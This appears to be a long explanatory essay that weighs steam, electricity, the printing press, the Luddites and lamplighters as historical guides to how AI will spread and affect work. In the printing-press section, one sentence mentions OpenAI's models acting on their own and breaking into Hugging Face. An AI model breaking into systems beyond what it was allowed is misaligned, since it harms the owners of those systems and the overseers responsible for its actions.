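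The effects of steam and electricity both came late, but for different reasons. Electric motors worked well long before owners had rebuilt their factories around them, whereas steam engines spread slowly because they weren't yet good or cheap enough for most uses. Like the early steam engine, AI is too unreliable for many jobs, but the cost of computing has fallen far faster than the cost of steam power did. Crafts noted that the age of steam had nothing like Moore's law.

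Information technology, a third case, added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, well above steam's best period, and about 1.8 points between 1996 and 2001. A more generous way of measuring computer prices explains perhaps 0.2 points of the gap. Crafts, in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, concluded that the real puzzle was why economists had expected more from computers so soon.

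The lags of about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity depend on when each is taken to have begun, which makes it hard to conclude that lags are getting shorter. Crafts's 2003 paper counts 80 years from Watt's engine, while the abstract of the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), gives about a hundred. Counting from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 would add more than fifty years to either figure. For AI, a 40-year lag would end in 2062 if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, but would have ended in 1996 if counted from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name.

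Steam shows that one technology can have different lags in different uses. The first major railway line opened in 1830, investors had built the main routes by the early 1850s, and railways made their largest contribution in the next two decades. Steam engines in mills made theirs after 1870. If AI behaves like steam in this respect, its lags in programming and medicine could be quite different, and no single number would describe its diffusion.

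Electrification is also only one of the episodes a forecaster could choose. The economist Paul Krugman calls it a good choice but would give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which had no radical new technology behind it, and the computer boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early. The computer boom is the more awkward case for optimists about AI, because it suggests that the gains may arrive on time and then stop.

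### Narayanan and Kapoor's stages

*AI as Normal Technology* turns this history into a general account of how a technology comes to affect the world. Narayanan and Kapoor start from three stages, invention, innovation and diffusion, and then divide diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, gives an example of each:

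1. Invention produces new methods and capabilities, such as large language models.
2. Innovation turns them into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. In early adoption, individuals learn to use the products, for instance to make simple apps.
4. In adaptation, organisations and laws change to make full use of them.

Each stage has its own speed limit. A model may do well on a test but be too unreliable to sell as a product, and people need time to learn to use even a good product. Adaptation is usually the slowest stage, because it often requires many people to agree. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology gives the example of American air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

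The publisher Tim O'Reilly uses factory electrification to illustrate the stages. Owners adopted electricity when they replaced the steam engine with a motor, and adapted to it when they rebuilt the factory. In these terms, the forty-year delay David describes was mostly a wait for factories to adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this long chain gives people many chances to influence what AI does, so how fast laboratories improve their models matters less than it seems. They also think AI has less to improve in today's workplaces than electricity had in the factories of 1900, because earlier technologies have already sped up many of the tasks that AI does well and the remaining bottlenecks often come from regulation. In law and scientific research, they expect competition to cancel part of the gain. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many documents, the court has more to read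 and neither side is better off.

### Objections to the electricity comparison

Critics have attacked the comparison itself. Electricity companies had to build power stations and run wires to each customer, but AI arrives over an internet that most people already use. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, therefore prefers to compare AI with search engines, social media and smartphones, which took years to spread instead of decades. (AI companies do still have to find enough electricity for their own data centres.)

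Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that instant access has made diffusion slightly faster. It feels much faster because people who hear of a new use for AI have to decide at once whether to try it, whereas in the 1990s most people heard about the internet years before they could afford it.

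But their example also supports the critics. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it made ChatGPT choose the kind of model automatically, and the use of thinking models rose sharply. Power companies couldn't rearrange their customers' factories, but an AI developer can sometimes build a better habit into its product so that users don't have to learn it.

Another objection is that AI may help with its own adoption. An insurer that wants AI to handle claims has to connect it to old databases, write new procedures and train staff, and AI can do some of that work. A reader of AI as Normal Technology asked what would happen if AI reduced the organisational bottlenecks that the forecast of slow adoption depends on.

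Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits lie outside AI systems, so better technical design can't remove them. This argument works well for laws, liability and the need for other people's consent, but less well for the labour of reorganising. Part of the delay David described came from a shortage of people who knew how to design an electric factory, and electric motors couldn't help with that work. AI systems can at least draft a new workflow, so this part of the lag may be shorter for AI, though nobody has measured by how much.

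Slow adoption does not prove that a technology is ordinary. *AI is not normal technology* argues that the pace of adoption tells us about the institutions adopting a technology, not about the technology itself. A company might take twenty years to hand most of its decisions to machines, and the result could still be unlike anything electricity did. On this view, electricity is a poor analogy because earlier technologies helped people to think, while AI imitates thinking. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan expects AI to approach human-level ability over a few decades and replace people in much of what they do.

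Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They say "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, but that it wouldn't have shown their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, but they don't expect its effects to be small or predictable. A legal scholar writing in Jotwell expects the label to be misread but thinks the misreadings will be constructive.

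### Whether anything could prove the forecast wrong

The same German-speaking reader asked what would refute the theory if both fast and slow diffusion, and both small and large harms, can count as normal. Narayanan and Kapoor made this question harder to answer in September 2025, when they wrote that their thesis seems "almost tautological" to many readers and that they regard it as a very weak claim. Such a weak claim gives little reason to expect decades of delay instead of years.

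Their essay does make stronger claims that evidence can count against. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models forecast better than the median member of the public and projected that they would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. This does not yet refute the forecasting prediction, because matching the best forecasters would not mean outperforming them.

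*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not obviously against the donor's interest, so the study doesn't directly test the prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but it makes that prediction harder to believe.

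The largest risk to the theory is recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would not lead to superintelligence, because the outside limits would remain. In 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving it. Yet they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* asks in its subtitle whether developers can build human-level AI in an "ivory tower". If AI has to learn from work in real businesses, slow diffusion would also slow the research.

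The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, but the company used its own models to make the ratings. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. This suggests AI now does much of the labour of research but still falls short on judgement.

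### How far AI has spread

AI has gained users far faster than electricity did. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT's weekly users quadrupled in 14 months, from 200 million in August 2024 to 800 million in October 2025. This happened even though Narayanan and Kapoor had seen signs that the early rush had run out of curious people, because ChatGPT took about a year after its first two months to grow from 100 million users to 200 million.

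Businesses have moved more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau, rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same survey question. That pace is about six percentage points a year. The share of factories' mechanical power that came from electric motors grew by an average of a little over two points a year between 1899 and 1919. The two measures aren't equivalent, because a firm can count as a user of AI if a few employees ask a chatbot for help.

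Hours of work make a fairer comparison. According to Narayanan's 2025 slides, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found that the share of work hours spent using it rose from 4.1 percent in November 2024 to 5.7 percent in August 2025. That is also about two points a year, close to the pace at which motors took over factory power. Nine months of survey answers are weak evidence for a trend, and adoption often speeds up after a slow start. The surveys may also miss AI that runs inside company software without a person operating it, a criticism that *AI is not normal technology* makes of Narayanan and Kapoor's figures.

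Even a small share of hours can matter to productivity. If AI makes each hour in which people use it a quarter more productive, using it in 5.7 percent of hours would raise output per hour by about 1.4 percent. Spread over the time between the release of ChatGPT and August 2025, that is roughly half a percentage point a year, more than steam contributed per year in its best two decades. The assumption is generous, because time saved on one task doesn't always lead to more output. Still, AI could be following electricity's path and already be contributing far more than steam did at the same stage.

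Company profits fit the slow forecast better. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. There is a similar gap in programming. MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't increase. Writing code was only one of several steps, and speeding it up didn't speed up the others.

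The best evidence against the slow forecast comes from companies that build AI. Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic resembles the new industries that electrified first, because it has few old systems to replace and its staff know the technology unusually well. The figure shows that adaptation can take little more than a year in favourable conditions, but it is the company's own, and most employers are more like the owners of old factories. Spending on AI is also growing quickly. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a single source, that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July.

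The economy as a whole showed little sign of upheaval by the spring of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market because American GDP growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. This fits their forecast that the world of 2027 would look much like that of 2025, but it would also fit a forecast of sudden change in 2030.

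The adoption figures therefore test only the early part of the electricity comparison. They support the claim that people get access to a technology before they use it seriously, and use it seriously before it brings profit. Less than four years have passed since ChatGPT appeared, so the figures can't yet show how long these gaps will last. In 1885, less than four years after the New York and London power stations opened, almost no factory ran on electric motors. An observer then would have had little way to tell whether the wait would be fifteen years or forty.

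Steam and electricity are also poor guides to harm, where the comparison with AI is weakest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the speed limits on adoption don't protect people from misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A hospital may need years to change its procedures before AI improves its care, but a criminal can attack its computers with the same model as soon as it is available. So Kapoor and Narayanan rely on stronger defences for safety, while Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs, wants governments to restrict what AI companies can release.

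## The printing press as a model for computing and AI

Steam and electricity changed how people made and moved things. Writers who are more interested in how AI will affect knowledge, politics and schooling usually compare it with the printing press, which Johannes Gutenberg developed in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. They first used the comparison for the internet.

### From the internet to AI

In 1962 the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan argued in *The Gutenberg Galaxy* that electronic media were bringing back a kind of spoken culture that print had displaced. In 2007 the Danish scholar Lars Ole Sauerberg called the centuries of print a "Gutenberg Parenthesis", a temporary gap between two ages of speech, the second of which began with the internet. Graham objects in *The Printing Press as Metaphor* (Digital Humanities Quarterly, 2016) that the two ages are not much alike. For example,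 having no privacy among a few hundred villagers is very different from having none in a network of billions.

Others used printing to forecast the internet's effects. In 1998, James Dewar concluded from the comparison that unintended effects would matter most. In a VoxEU column, the economist Jeremiah Dittmar called printing arguably the closest historical parallel to the internet.

People who compare AI to the printing press often expect it to bring enlightenment. In *Closer to Language than Steam*, Fang, Tao and Li (2025) credit the press with rapid growth in literacy and science, and expect AI to go further because it can analyse information as well as spread it. They quote a Brookings report that calls AI "the biggest thing since Johannes Gutenberg's 15th century printing press".

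The Reformation, which split the Catholic Church after 1517, also serves as a warning, because a century of religious wars followed it. In Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019), Dittmar suggests that today's political turmoil may echo the "printing fever" of Gutenberg's time. In this comparison, the danger comes from competition for people's attention online and on 24-hour news channels.

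In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) use a comparison with printing to argue against the idea of a singularity. They argue that a language model, like print or a library catalogue, is a way of using what other people have written, and that stories about superintelligent agents distract from this. This description fits a chatbot that summarises documents. It fits less well when a model acts on its own, which a book or catalogue cannot do, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

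### Why Gutenberg became the standard comparison

Graham attributes the comparison's popularity mostly to commercial motives. Publishers sell books with titles such as *From Gutenberg to Zuckerberg*, whose cover shows a printing press giving off a wi-fi signal. Even Asa Briggs and Peter Burke, who write in their history of the media that there was no clean break with Gutenberg, subtitled it *From Gutenberg to the Internet*. Technology companies have a similar motive, since a founder who promises a revolution attracts more investors than one who promises gradual change.

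The comparison is also conveniently vague, a complaint Qadri and colleagues make about its use for AI. Graham attributes the vagueness to people using the press, a single object, to stand for a whole system of schools, booksellers, trade and new reading habits. She adds that the comparison treats computers as communications devices, which suits literary scholars, although computers also have a long history in calculation.

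This explains why the comparison sells but, as Graham acknowledges, doesn't show whether it is accurate. The commercial motive also can't fully explain why people choose printing over the telegraph or the steam engine, which were revolutionary too. Some of the appeal must come from a real similarity between the press and the internet, which both made it cheaper to spread words.

### Eisenstein and Johns

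Much of the comparison's authority comes from the American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, who published *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* in 1979. She complained that many histories of the last five centuries did not mention printing. She argued that printing changed European learning in three ways.

- **Dissemination.** Scholars could gather many more books in one place, so they could compare texts that their predecessors had to travel to see.
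- **Standardisation.** Copies of an edition were nearly alike, so astronomers in different cities could discuss the same table and send in corrections.
- **Preservation.** Scribes introduced new errors each time they copied a text, and a fire could destroy the only copy. Hundreds of printed copies were much harder to lose.

Together, these changes let knowledge accumulate. In a passage quoted on the blog A Working Library, Eisenstein describes how sixteenth-century scholars recovered the achievements of the ancient Greeks and then quickly surpassed them. Later generations could build on the scholars' work instead of searching for fragments of it. She concludes that learning needs "typographical fixity", the stability of a printed text, to advance rapidly.

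People who cite Eisenstein often claim more than she did. In the introduction to the shorter 1983 version of her book, she calls printing "an agent, not the agent" of change in Western Europe, as quoted in Whiki's page of reading notes, *Eisenstein 1983*.

The British historian Adrian Johns attacked the idea of fixity in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), arguing that printing alone did not make early books reliable. According to Times Higher Education's *Printing practice done by the book*, he describes a trade full of piracy, unauthorised abridgements and plagiarism. The Venetian printer Aldus Manutius, for instance, complained repeatedly about counterfeits of his books between 1502 and 1507, according to the online archive Primary Sources on Copyright. Johns concluded that printers, authors and scientific societies had to work to make printed books trustworthy.

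An edition of Ovid's poems partly supports both historians. Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing* recounts that a printer in Bologna produced the first edition in 1471, full of mistakes. A much better one came out in Rome a few months later, but readers treated the first as authoritative and forgot the second. Printing had made a text stable and widely available, as Eisenstein's theory predicts, but that text was the one full of mistakes.

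The two historians debated the question in the American Historical Review in February 2002, under the title "How Revolutionary Was the Print Revolution?". According to Cambridge University Press, Eisenstein reaffirmed in a new essay for a later edition of her book that printing brought about a communications revolution. The literary historian Peter Stallybrass reports that most scholars in the field thought Johns had finally discredited her thesis, but Stallybrass argues that printing's effects were even stronger than she had proposed.

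Eisenstein and Johns disagree partly because they compare early printed books with different things. Eisenstein compares them with manuscripts, while Johns stresses how far they fell short of the reliability that modern readers expect. A printed book of 1500 could be more uniform than a manuscript and still much less trustworthy than a modern textbook. Kirkus Reviews notes that Johns conceded some degree of fixity. His argument therefore weakens the claim that print automatically brought enlightenment more than it weakens the claim that print mattered.

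### What the press did for the Reformation

The standard claim is that the press caused the Reformation. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, reports that historians think the movement could not have spread without it. Cheap pamphlets in German made Martin Luther the first best-selling author. The authorities also found them hard to stop, because a Strasbourg printer who wanted to sell a work from Wittenberg, Luther's town, usually reprinted it instead of shipping copies 500 kilometres.

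But printers had been working for almost seventy years before Luther's protest in 1517, and had sold Bibles in German since 1466. Dittmar's count of cities that had presses by 1500, using twentieth-century borders, shows how loosely printing and Protestantism went together:

| Country | Cities with a press by 1500 | Share of its historic cities | Religion around 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 4 | 21% | Divided |
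| Denmark | 2 | 20% | Lutheran |
| Netherlands | 11 | 18% | Divided, with Calvinists in power |
| Germany | 40 | 16% | Divided |
| Italy | 56 | 14% | Catholic |
| France | 39 | 11% | Mostly Catholic |
| Spain | 24 | 9% | Catholic |
| Sweden | 1 | 5% | Lutheran |
| England | 3 | 2% | Protestant |

The four countries with the highest shares all became Protestant or divided, which gives the standard claim some support. But Italy had more printing cities than Germany and stayed Catholic, while England and Sweden had hardly any printing cities and became Protestant because their kings broke with Rome.

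Protection by rulers was also crucial in Germany. In 1415 a Church council burned the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus, whose ideas resembled Luther's. After the emperor outlawed Luther in 1521, Frederick the Wise, the ruler of Saxony, hid him in a castle. There Luther translated the New Testament into lively German, and his version sold far better than the stiff earlier ones. But most Germans could not read it, and they learned of the new ideas from preachers or people who read pamphlets aloud.

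Hus's followers also controlled much of Bohemia by force for years without any presses, so a religious revolt could survive without printing if it had powerful protectors. Printing added speed and reach, since Luther's arguments could be on sale in distant cities within weeks. Applying this to AI would require deciding who corresponds to the princes, and the comparison alone doesn't identify them.

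### Dittmar's study of European cities

Economists had found no effect of printing on national output, partly because books were a tiny share of the economy. Dittmar looked for an effect in cities instead. Records of city incomes are scarce, so he used population growth as a sign of prosperity. Deaths exceeded births in the cities of the time, so a city grew only if it attracted migrants.

Printers set up presses in 205 cities between 1450 and 1500, while the price of books fell by two-thirds. Over the next century, these cities grew about 20 percentage points more than cities without early presses. The gap hardly changed when Dittmar controlled for size, ports, universities, political status and other advantages. The cities with early presses had grown no faster than the others in the century before, which suggests that an earlier growth trend doesn't explain the gap.

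Printers might still have picked cities that were about to boom, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether a city got a press but has no other connection with its later growth. Printers cast their type from a mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and they kept the method secret. The first known printed instructions date from 1540. Nearly all the early printers elsewhere were Germans, and most had trained with Gutenberg and his partners or with their former apprentices. They took the method with them as they spread out from Mainz, so cities nearby were more likely to get a press.

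Dittmar then estimated the effect using only the differences in adoption that distance from Mainz predicts. By this method, early presses added 78 percentage points to a city's growth between 1500 and 1600. As a check, he repeated the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no significant effect with any of them. Before printing, distance from Mainz had no significant connection with city growth.

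The method is clever, but the 78-point figure is very uncertain, as its standard error implies a 95 percent range from about 1 percent to more than 200 percent. Dittmar also calculates that printing accounted for between 18 and 68 percent of all city growth in that century. That estimate assumes that cities with presses did not grow at the expense of cities without them. He offers evidence for this, but it is a strong assumption because cities grew by attracting migrants.

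The benefit also depended on where the press was. Ports with early presses grew much faster than other ports, but cities without a port gained little, and the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Dittmar's explanation is that printed books taught merchants useful skills. The first known printed mathematics textbook, from Treviso in 1478, was for young people going into trade, and hundreds of manuals on arithmetic, bookkeeping and business followed. A merchant could profit from them most where ships could carry his goods cheaply. (The port result rests on only 16 ports with early presses.)

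By 1800 the printing cities' unadjusted lead had shrunk to 7 percentage points, although it remained large after adjustment for other advantages. War was one reason, with the output of German presses falling by about 80 percent during the Thirty Years' War, a largely religious conflict that began in 1618. Dittmar suggests that the religious conflict people used printing to promote may have offset some of printing's economic benefits. His study therefore gives some support to both the hopeful and the fearful version of the analogy.

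### What Gutenberg's printers depended on

Printers needed paper as well as Gutenberg's invention, and papermaking had taken centuries to reach Germany. Muslim Spain and Sicily had paper mills in the tenth century, while Germany had them only from about 1390. Without paper, printers would have had to use parchment, which is made from animal skins and is too expensive for cheap books. However, Dittmar found that cities close to a paper mill were no more likely to get a press.

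Printers also needed credit, because a full set of equipment cost someone who couldn't cast type as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years. Printers also had to pay for paper and labour long before the books sold. Many early printers wandered from town to town looking for a merchant or bishop to back them. Of the roughly 100 printing houses operating in Venice before 1490, only ten survived to the end of the century, according to Engelsberg Ideas.

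Books were also hard to sell because they were heavy, spoiled in the damp, and rose in price by 20 percent when carried about 360 kilometres. Printers often sent them as unbound sheets, and many traded at the Frankfurt fairs, where they could also settle debts. They could draw on the manuscript trade's existing customers and dealers. Students at Paris, Oxford and Bologna had been renting books in sections since the thirteenth century so that several people could copy the same text at once.

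Movable type was also older than Gutenberg. The Chinese inventor Bi Sheng made it from baked clay in the 1040s, and Korean printers printed a book with metal type in 1377. Most Chinese printers still kept carving whole pages into wooden blocks until the nineteenth century. Written Chinese uses thousands of characters, so a set of type was huge, and a printer who kept the blocks could make a few more copies whenever someone wanted them. In Korea, the royal court controlled most of the metal type and printed small numbers of books, mainly for officials. Neither country had anything like the Reformation, though China had a large trade in cheap printed books. This is good evidence that movable type alone doesn't explain what happened in Europe.

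Handwriting survived alongside the press. Wealthy collectors such as Federico da Montefeltro, the ruler of Urbino, preferred manuscripts for their beauty. The Cretan scribe Zacharias Callierges became a printer and went back to copying when his press failed. Merchants, lawyers and governments kept most of their records by hand until the typewriter arrived in the late nineteenth century.

### Filippo de Strata's complaint

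Scribes in Venice did feel the competition. In 1473 or 1474 Filippo de Strata, a friar and scribe on the island of Murano, asked the city's ruler, Doge Nicolò Marcello, to suppress the printing presses. In his Latin address, translated in History of Information's *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing*, he complains that printers sell their books for almost nothing "while a true writer [scribe] dies of hunger". He warns that girls are reading Ovid and learning to sin, and calls writing "a maiden with a pen, a harlot in print". He sent the Doge a handwritten book of saints' lives with the address and hinted that he would welcome a reward.

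Filippo also had more serious objections. *Litre de stampa son caliginose* (Delloso, 2015), a thesis on his writings, finds three main concerns: the copyists' lost income, errors in printed texts (especially sacred ones), and the education of students, who he believed could absorb a text only by copying it out. His worry about errors was reasonable, as the Bologna Ovid shows, and the humanist Niccolò Perotti had complained in 1470 that books were so inaccurate that it would have been better not to print them. But Filippo exaggerated in claiming that printers were getting rich, since many had just gone bankrupt in the crisis of 1472–73.

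The Doge ignored Filippo. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* uses the story to argue that opponents of AI will probably lose too, because most Venetians who could read were not scribes and wanted cheaper books. An important difference, which the article acknowledges, is that AI threatens lawyers, doctors and journalists, who have far more influence than scribes had. The outcome in Venice is also weak evidence of whether Filippo was right. Readers kept the cheap books, but printers and scholars still had to deal with the errors. His complaint about education resembles the modern one that students who let a chatbot write for them don't learn. But a student who bought a printed book still had to read it, whereas a chatbot can also do much of the reading.

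### What carries over to language models

Printing most resembles AI in making what other people have written easier to get. It made books much cheaper before readers had good ways to tell which ones to trust. In Venice, the state left the trade almost uncontrolled until 1515, when, according to Primary Sources on Copyright, it appointed an official to review books, at first mainly for the quality of the texts. Chatbots have created a similar problem, since anybody can get a fluent answer in seconds but checking it may take an hour. Farrell and colleagues point out that editors, peer review and libel law, which limited the harm from print, came about because people inside and outside the trade worked for them. The comparison therefore gives good reason to build similar safeguards around AI, but it doesn't show what they should be or how long they would take.

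The analogy between the printing press and language models does not extend to identical copies. Qadri and colleagues treat these copies as a result of the press's mechanism, and much of Eisenstein's argument depends on them. Two astronomers with the same printed table could find the same mistake on the same page, and the printer could correct it in the next edition. A language model usually composes a new answer for each person, and its developer may replace the model within a year. A company could save and publish an answer, but then it would be using the model to write an ordinary document. Someone who spots an error in a chatbot's reply can tell the chatbot, but the next person to ask the question may get the same error, a different one or none at all.

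## Luddites, lamplighters and horses as guides to the future of work

The scribes of Venice lost work to the printers, but writers who compare AI with the printing press seldom ask what the scribes did next. Two other comparisons address what happens to displaced workers, and they lead to opposite conclusions. Sam Altman made one of them in his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, where he wrote that "nobody is looking back at the past, wishing they were a lamplighter". In a podcast interview that Fortune (2025) reported, he said more generally, "We always find new jobs". On this view, old work disappears and people move on to better work that nobody could have described in advance.

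Wassily Leontief had drawn a gloomier lesson four decades earlier in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). Horses lost their place on farms once tractors arrived, and they did not move into better work. Leontief expected people to lose their place as the most important factor in production in the same way.

The Luddites come up in both arguments, usually as people who were foolish to fear machines. Their actual complaints were narrower than that.

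### What the Luddites demanded

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Many of them worked machines for a living. The knitters of Nottinghamshire objected to how some employers used the stocking frame, a knitting machine that was by then more than two hundred years old. According to EBSCO, the first attack, at Arnold near Nottingham on 11 March 1811, targeted frames that knitted wide fabric for cheap seamed stockings.

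The framework knitters listed their targets in a declaration of 1 January 1812, issued from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest" and reproduced in Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*. They would break frames that made shoddy goods, frames whose owners paid less than the prices agreed in 1809 and 1810, and frames whose owners did not pay knitters in coin. They did not ask for machine knitting to stop. They claimed that a charter from Charles II gave them the legal right to break these frames, and argued that Parliament had been tricked into making frame-breaking a serious crime.

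A magistrate's letter from Nottingham, included in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, supports this account. In many places a fifth of the frame workers had been out of work before the trouble started. Some hosiers, the merchants who gave out the knitting, took advantage by cutting pay, and then undersold the others in London. Grain was also scarce. The frame-breakers mostly targeted the wide frames and the hosiers who paid less. They seldom took anything, and when one of them carried off some cloth at Clifton, somebody sent it back the next day.

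The breakers did not always follow their own rules. The magistrate admitted that he could find no motive for some of the attacks. A poster from January 1812 offers £200 for the men who smashed five frames at Lenton. The knitters who used those frames testified that all five were working at the full price.

Yorkshire croppers finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface with heavy hand shears, and new machinery could do the same job with much less labour. At Linthwaite in March 1812, thirty or more men with blackened faces broke ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine, and threatened to blow up the building if they found machinery there again. Machines were taking the croppers' whole job, whereas employers in Nottinghamshire were using them to cut pay and quality. People who use the Luddites as a precedent for AI rarely say which of these situations they mean.

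The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* notes that the knitters and croppers also sent petitions and held public protests. Parliament, which had rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808, then made machine-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York and transported others to the colonies. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the Midlands and the north, although according to Transformer there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, in an industry that employed up to a million people.

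In March 1812, a writer signing himself "An Old Weaver" made Altman's argument in a Manchester handbill, telling spinners and weavers that "four times your number are employed since the invention of machinery". He compared the rioters with ferrymen who had rioted against a new bridge over the Thames. He may well have been right about the number of jobs. But he explained the increase by saying that little children could now earn their own living at the machines, which did not help a cropper who had served a seven-year apprenticeship.

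### Engels' pause

Average wages are a better test of whether workers as a whole gained. In 1845 Friedrich Engels, who later co-wrote the *Communist Manifesto*, accused English industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that he was largely right. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent, while the average real wage (adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 percent. Real wages did not grow at all between 1800 and 1830. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

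Robert Allen, an economic historian at Oxford, uses investment to explain both why wages lagged behind productivity and why they later kept up. The new techniques needed a lot of capital, which was scarce, so the return on it rose from about 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth. Profits doubled as a share of national income. Capitalists reinvested part of those profits in factories and machines, and by mid-century there was enough capital for wages to keep up with productivity. In Allen's model, each additional machine makes workers more valuable because somebody has to run it, so reinvested profits would raise wages much less if the new machines ran themselves.

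Not everyone accepts the figures. The economic historian Gregory Clark has argued for years that workers were the main winners, and one of his wage series rises by 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840. Another recent series, by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, rises by 35 percent. Allen considers Clark's series unconvincing. The most damaging objection comes from Nicholas Crafts, the economic historian who measured steam's contribution to growth, because he kept Allen's own wage data. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) uses newer estimates of output and finds that output per worker rose by about 38 percent, against 18 percent for wages. The gap remains but is much smaller.

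Crafts also separates workers' purchasing power from their share of national income, which Allen had to measure with one number. Purchasing power depends on the price of food, rent and clothes, while labour's share depends on the price of what Britain produced. Cotton cloth was getting much cheaper, but workers spent most of their money on other things. Measured against the prices of British output, wages roughly kept pace with productivity, and labour's share rose from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860. Profits also took a larger share, while on Crafts's figures the share going to landowners fell.

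Crafts blames slow technological progress for the slow rise in living standards. Output per worker grew by a little under 0.4 percent a year in the sixty years after 1770, while population growth tripled. Based on earlier experience, this faster population growth should have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820, but wages rose by nearly 12 percent. Crafts concludes that economists who want a historical case of rapid labour-saving technology reducing labour's share of income "must look elsewhere".

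Allen and Crafts still agree that a worker born in 1780 could have reached old age with a fairly small improvement in pay, which weakens the idea that gains arrive quickly. That is also an average, and some trades did far worse. In Bolton in 1826, after power looms had spread, 1,500 of the town's 6,000 handloom weavers had no work and another 1,500 had half their usual amount. A weaver who might have earned six shillings a day in 1792 was by then earning less than that in a week.

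### Who the lamplighters were

A lamplighter walked a fixed round at dusk with a ladder or a long pole, lit the street lamps, and came back at dawn to put them out. He also cleaned the glass and repaired the lamps, which burned oil at first, and gas from the early nineteenth century. In Robert Louis Stevenson's 1885 poem "The Lamplighter", a child wants to become a lamplighter when he grows up.

Electric light took a long time to replace lamplighters. Part of Broadway in New York had electric street lamps from 1880, yet Manhattan still had around 25,000 gas lamps in April 1907, when the lamplighters went on strike and most of the lamps stayed dark. Policemen tried to light them but made little progress, partly because they lacked ladders. The strike was an ordinary dispute over terms of work, but it could still disrupt much of the city because so many streets depended on lamplighters a generation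 after electric light arrived.

Electric lamps did not need someone to light them each evening, and clockwork and other automatic controls replaced many lamplighters even on streets that still had gas. A handful of people in London still look after about 1,500 gas lamps.

The lamplighter is a rather comfortable precedent because the trade was small and shrank over several decades, so much of the decline could happen as old men retired and young men took other work. Altman's sentence is about how people today would feel about the job. It doesn't mention what became of the men who lost it, or how the same sentence would sound if half the clerks in a country had to find other work within five years.

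Altman added that a lamplighter who saw today's world would find the prosperity all around him unimaginable. Maginative's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age* replies that the lamplighter was already surrounded by unimaginable prosperity in his own day and had no access to it. It accepts that people are richer now but argues that a rich society can still leave some people out, which is also the worry behind the comparison with horses.

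### Railways, tractors and horses

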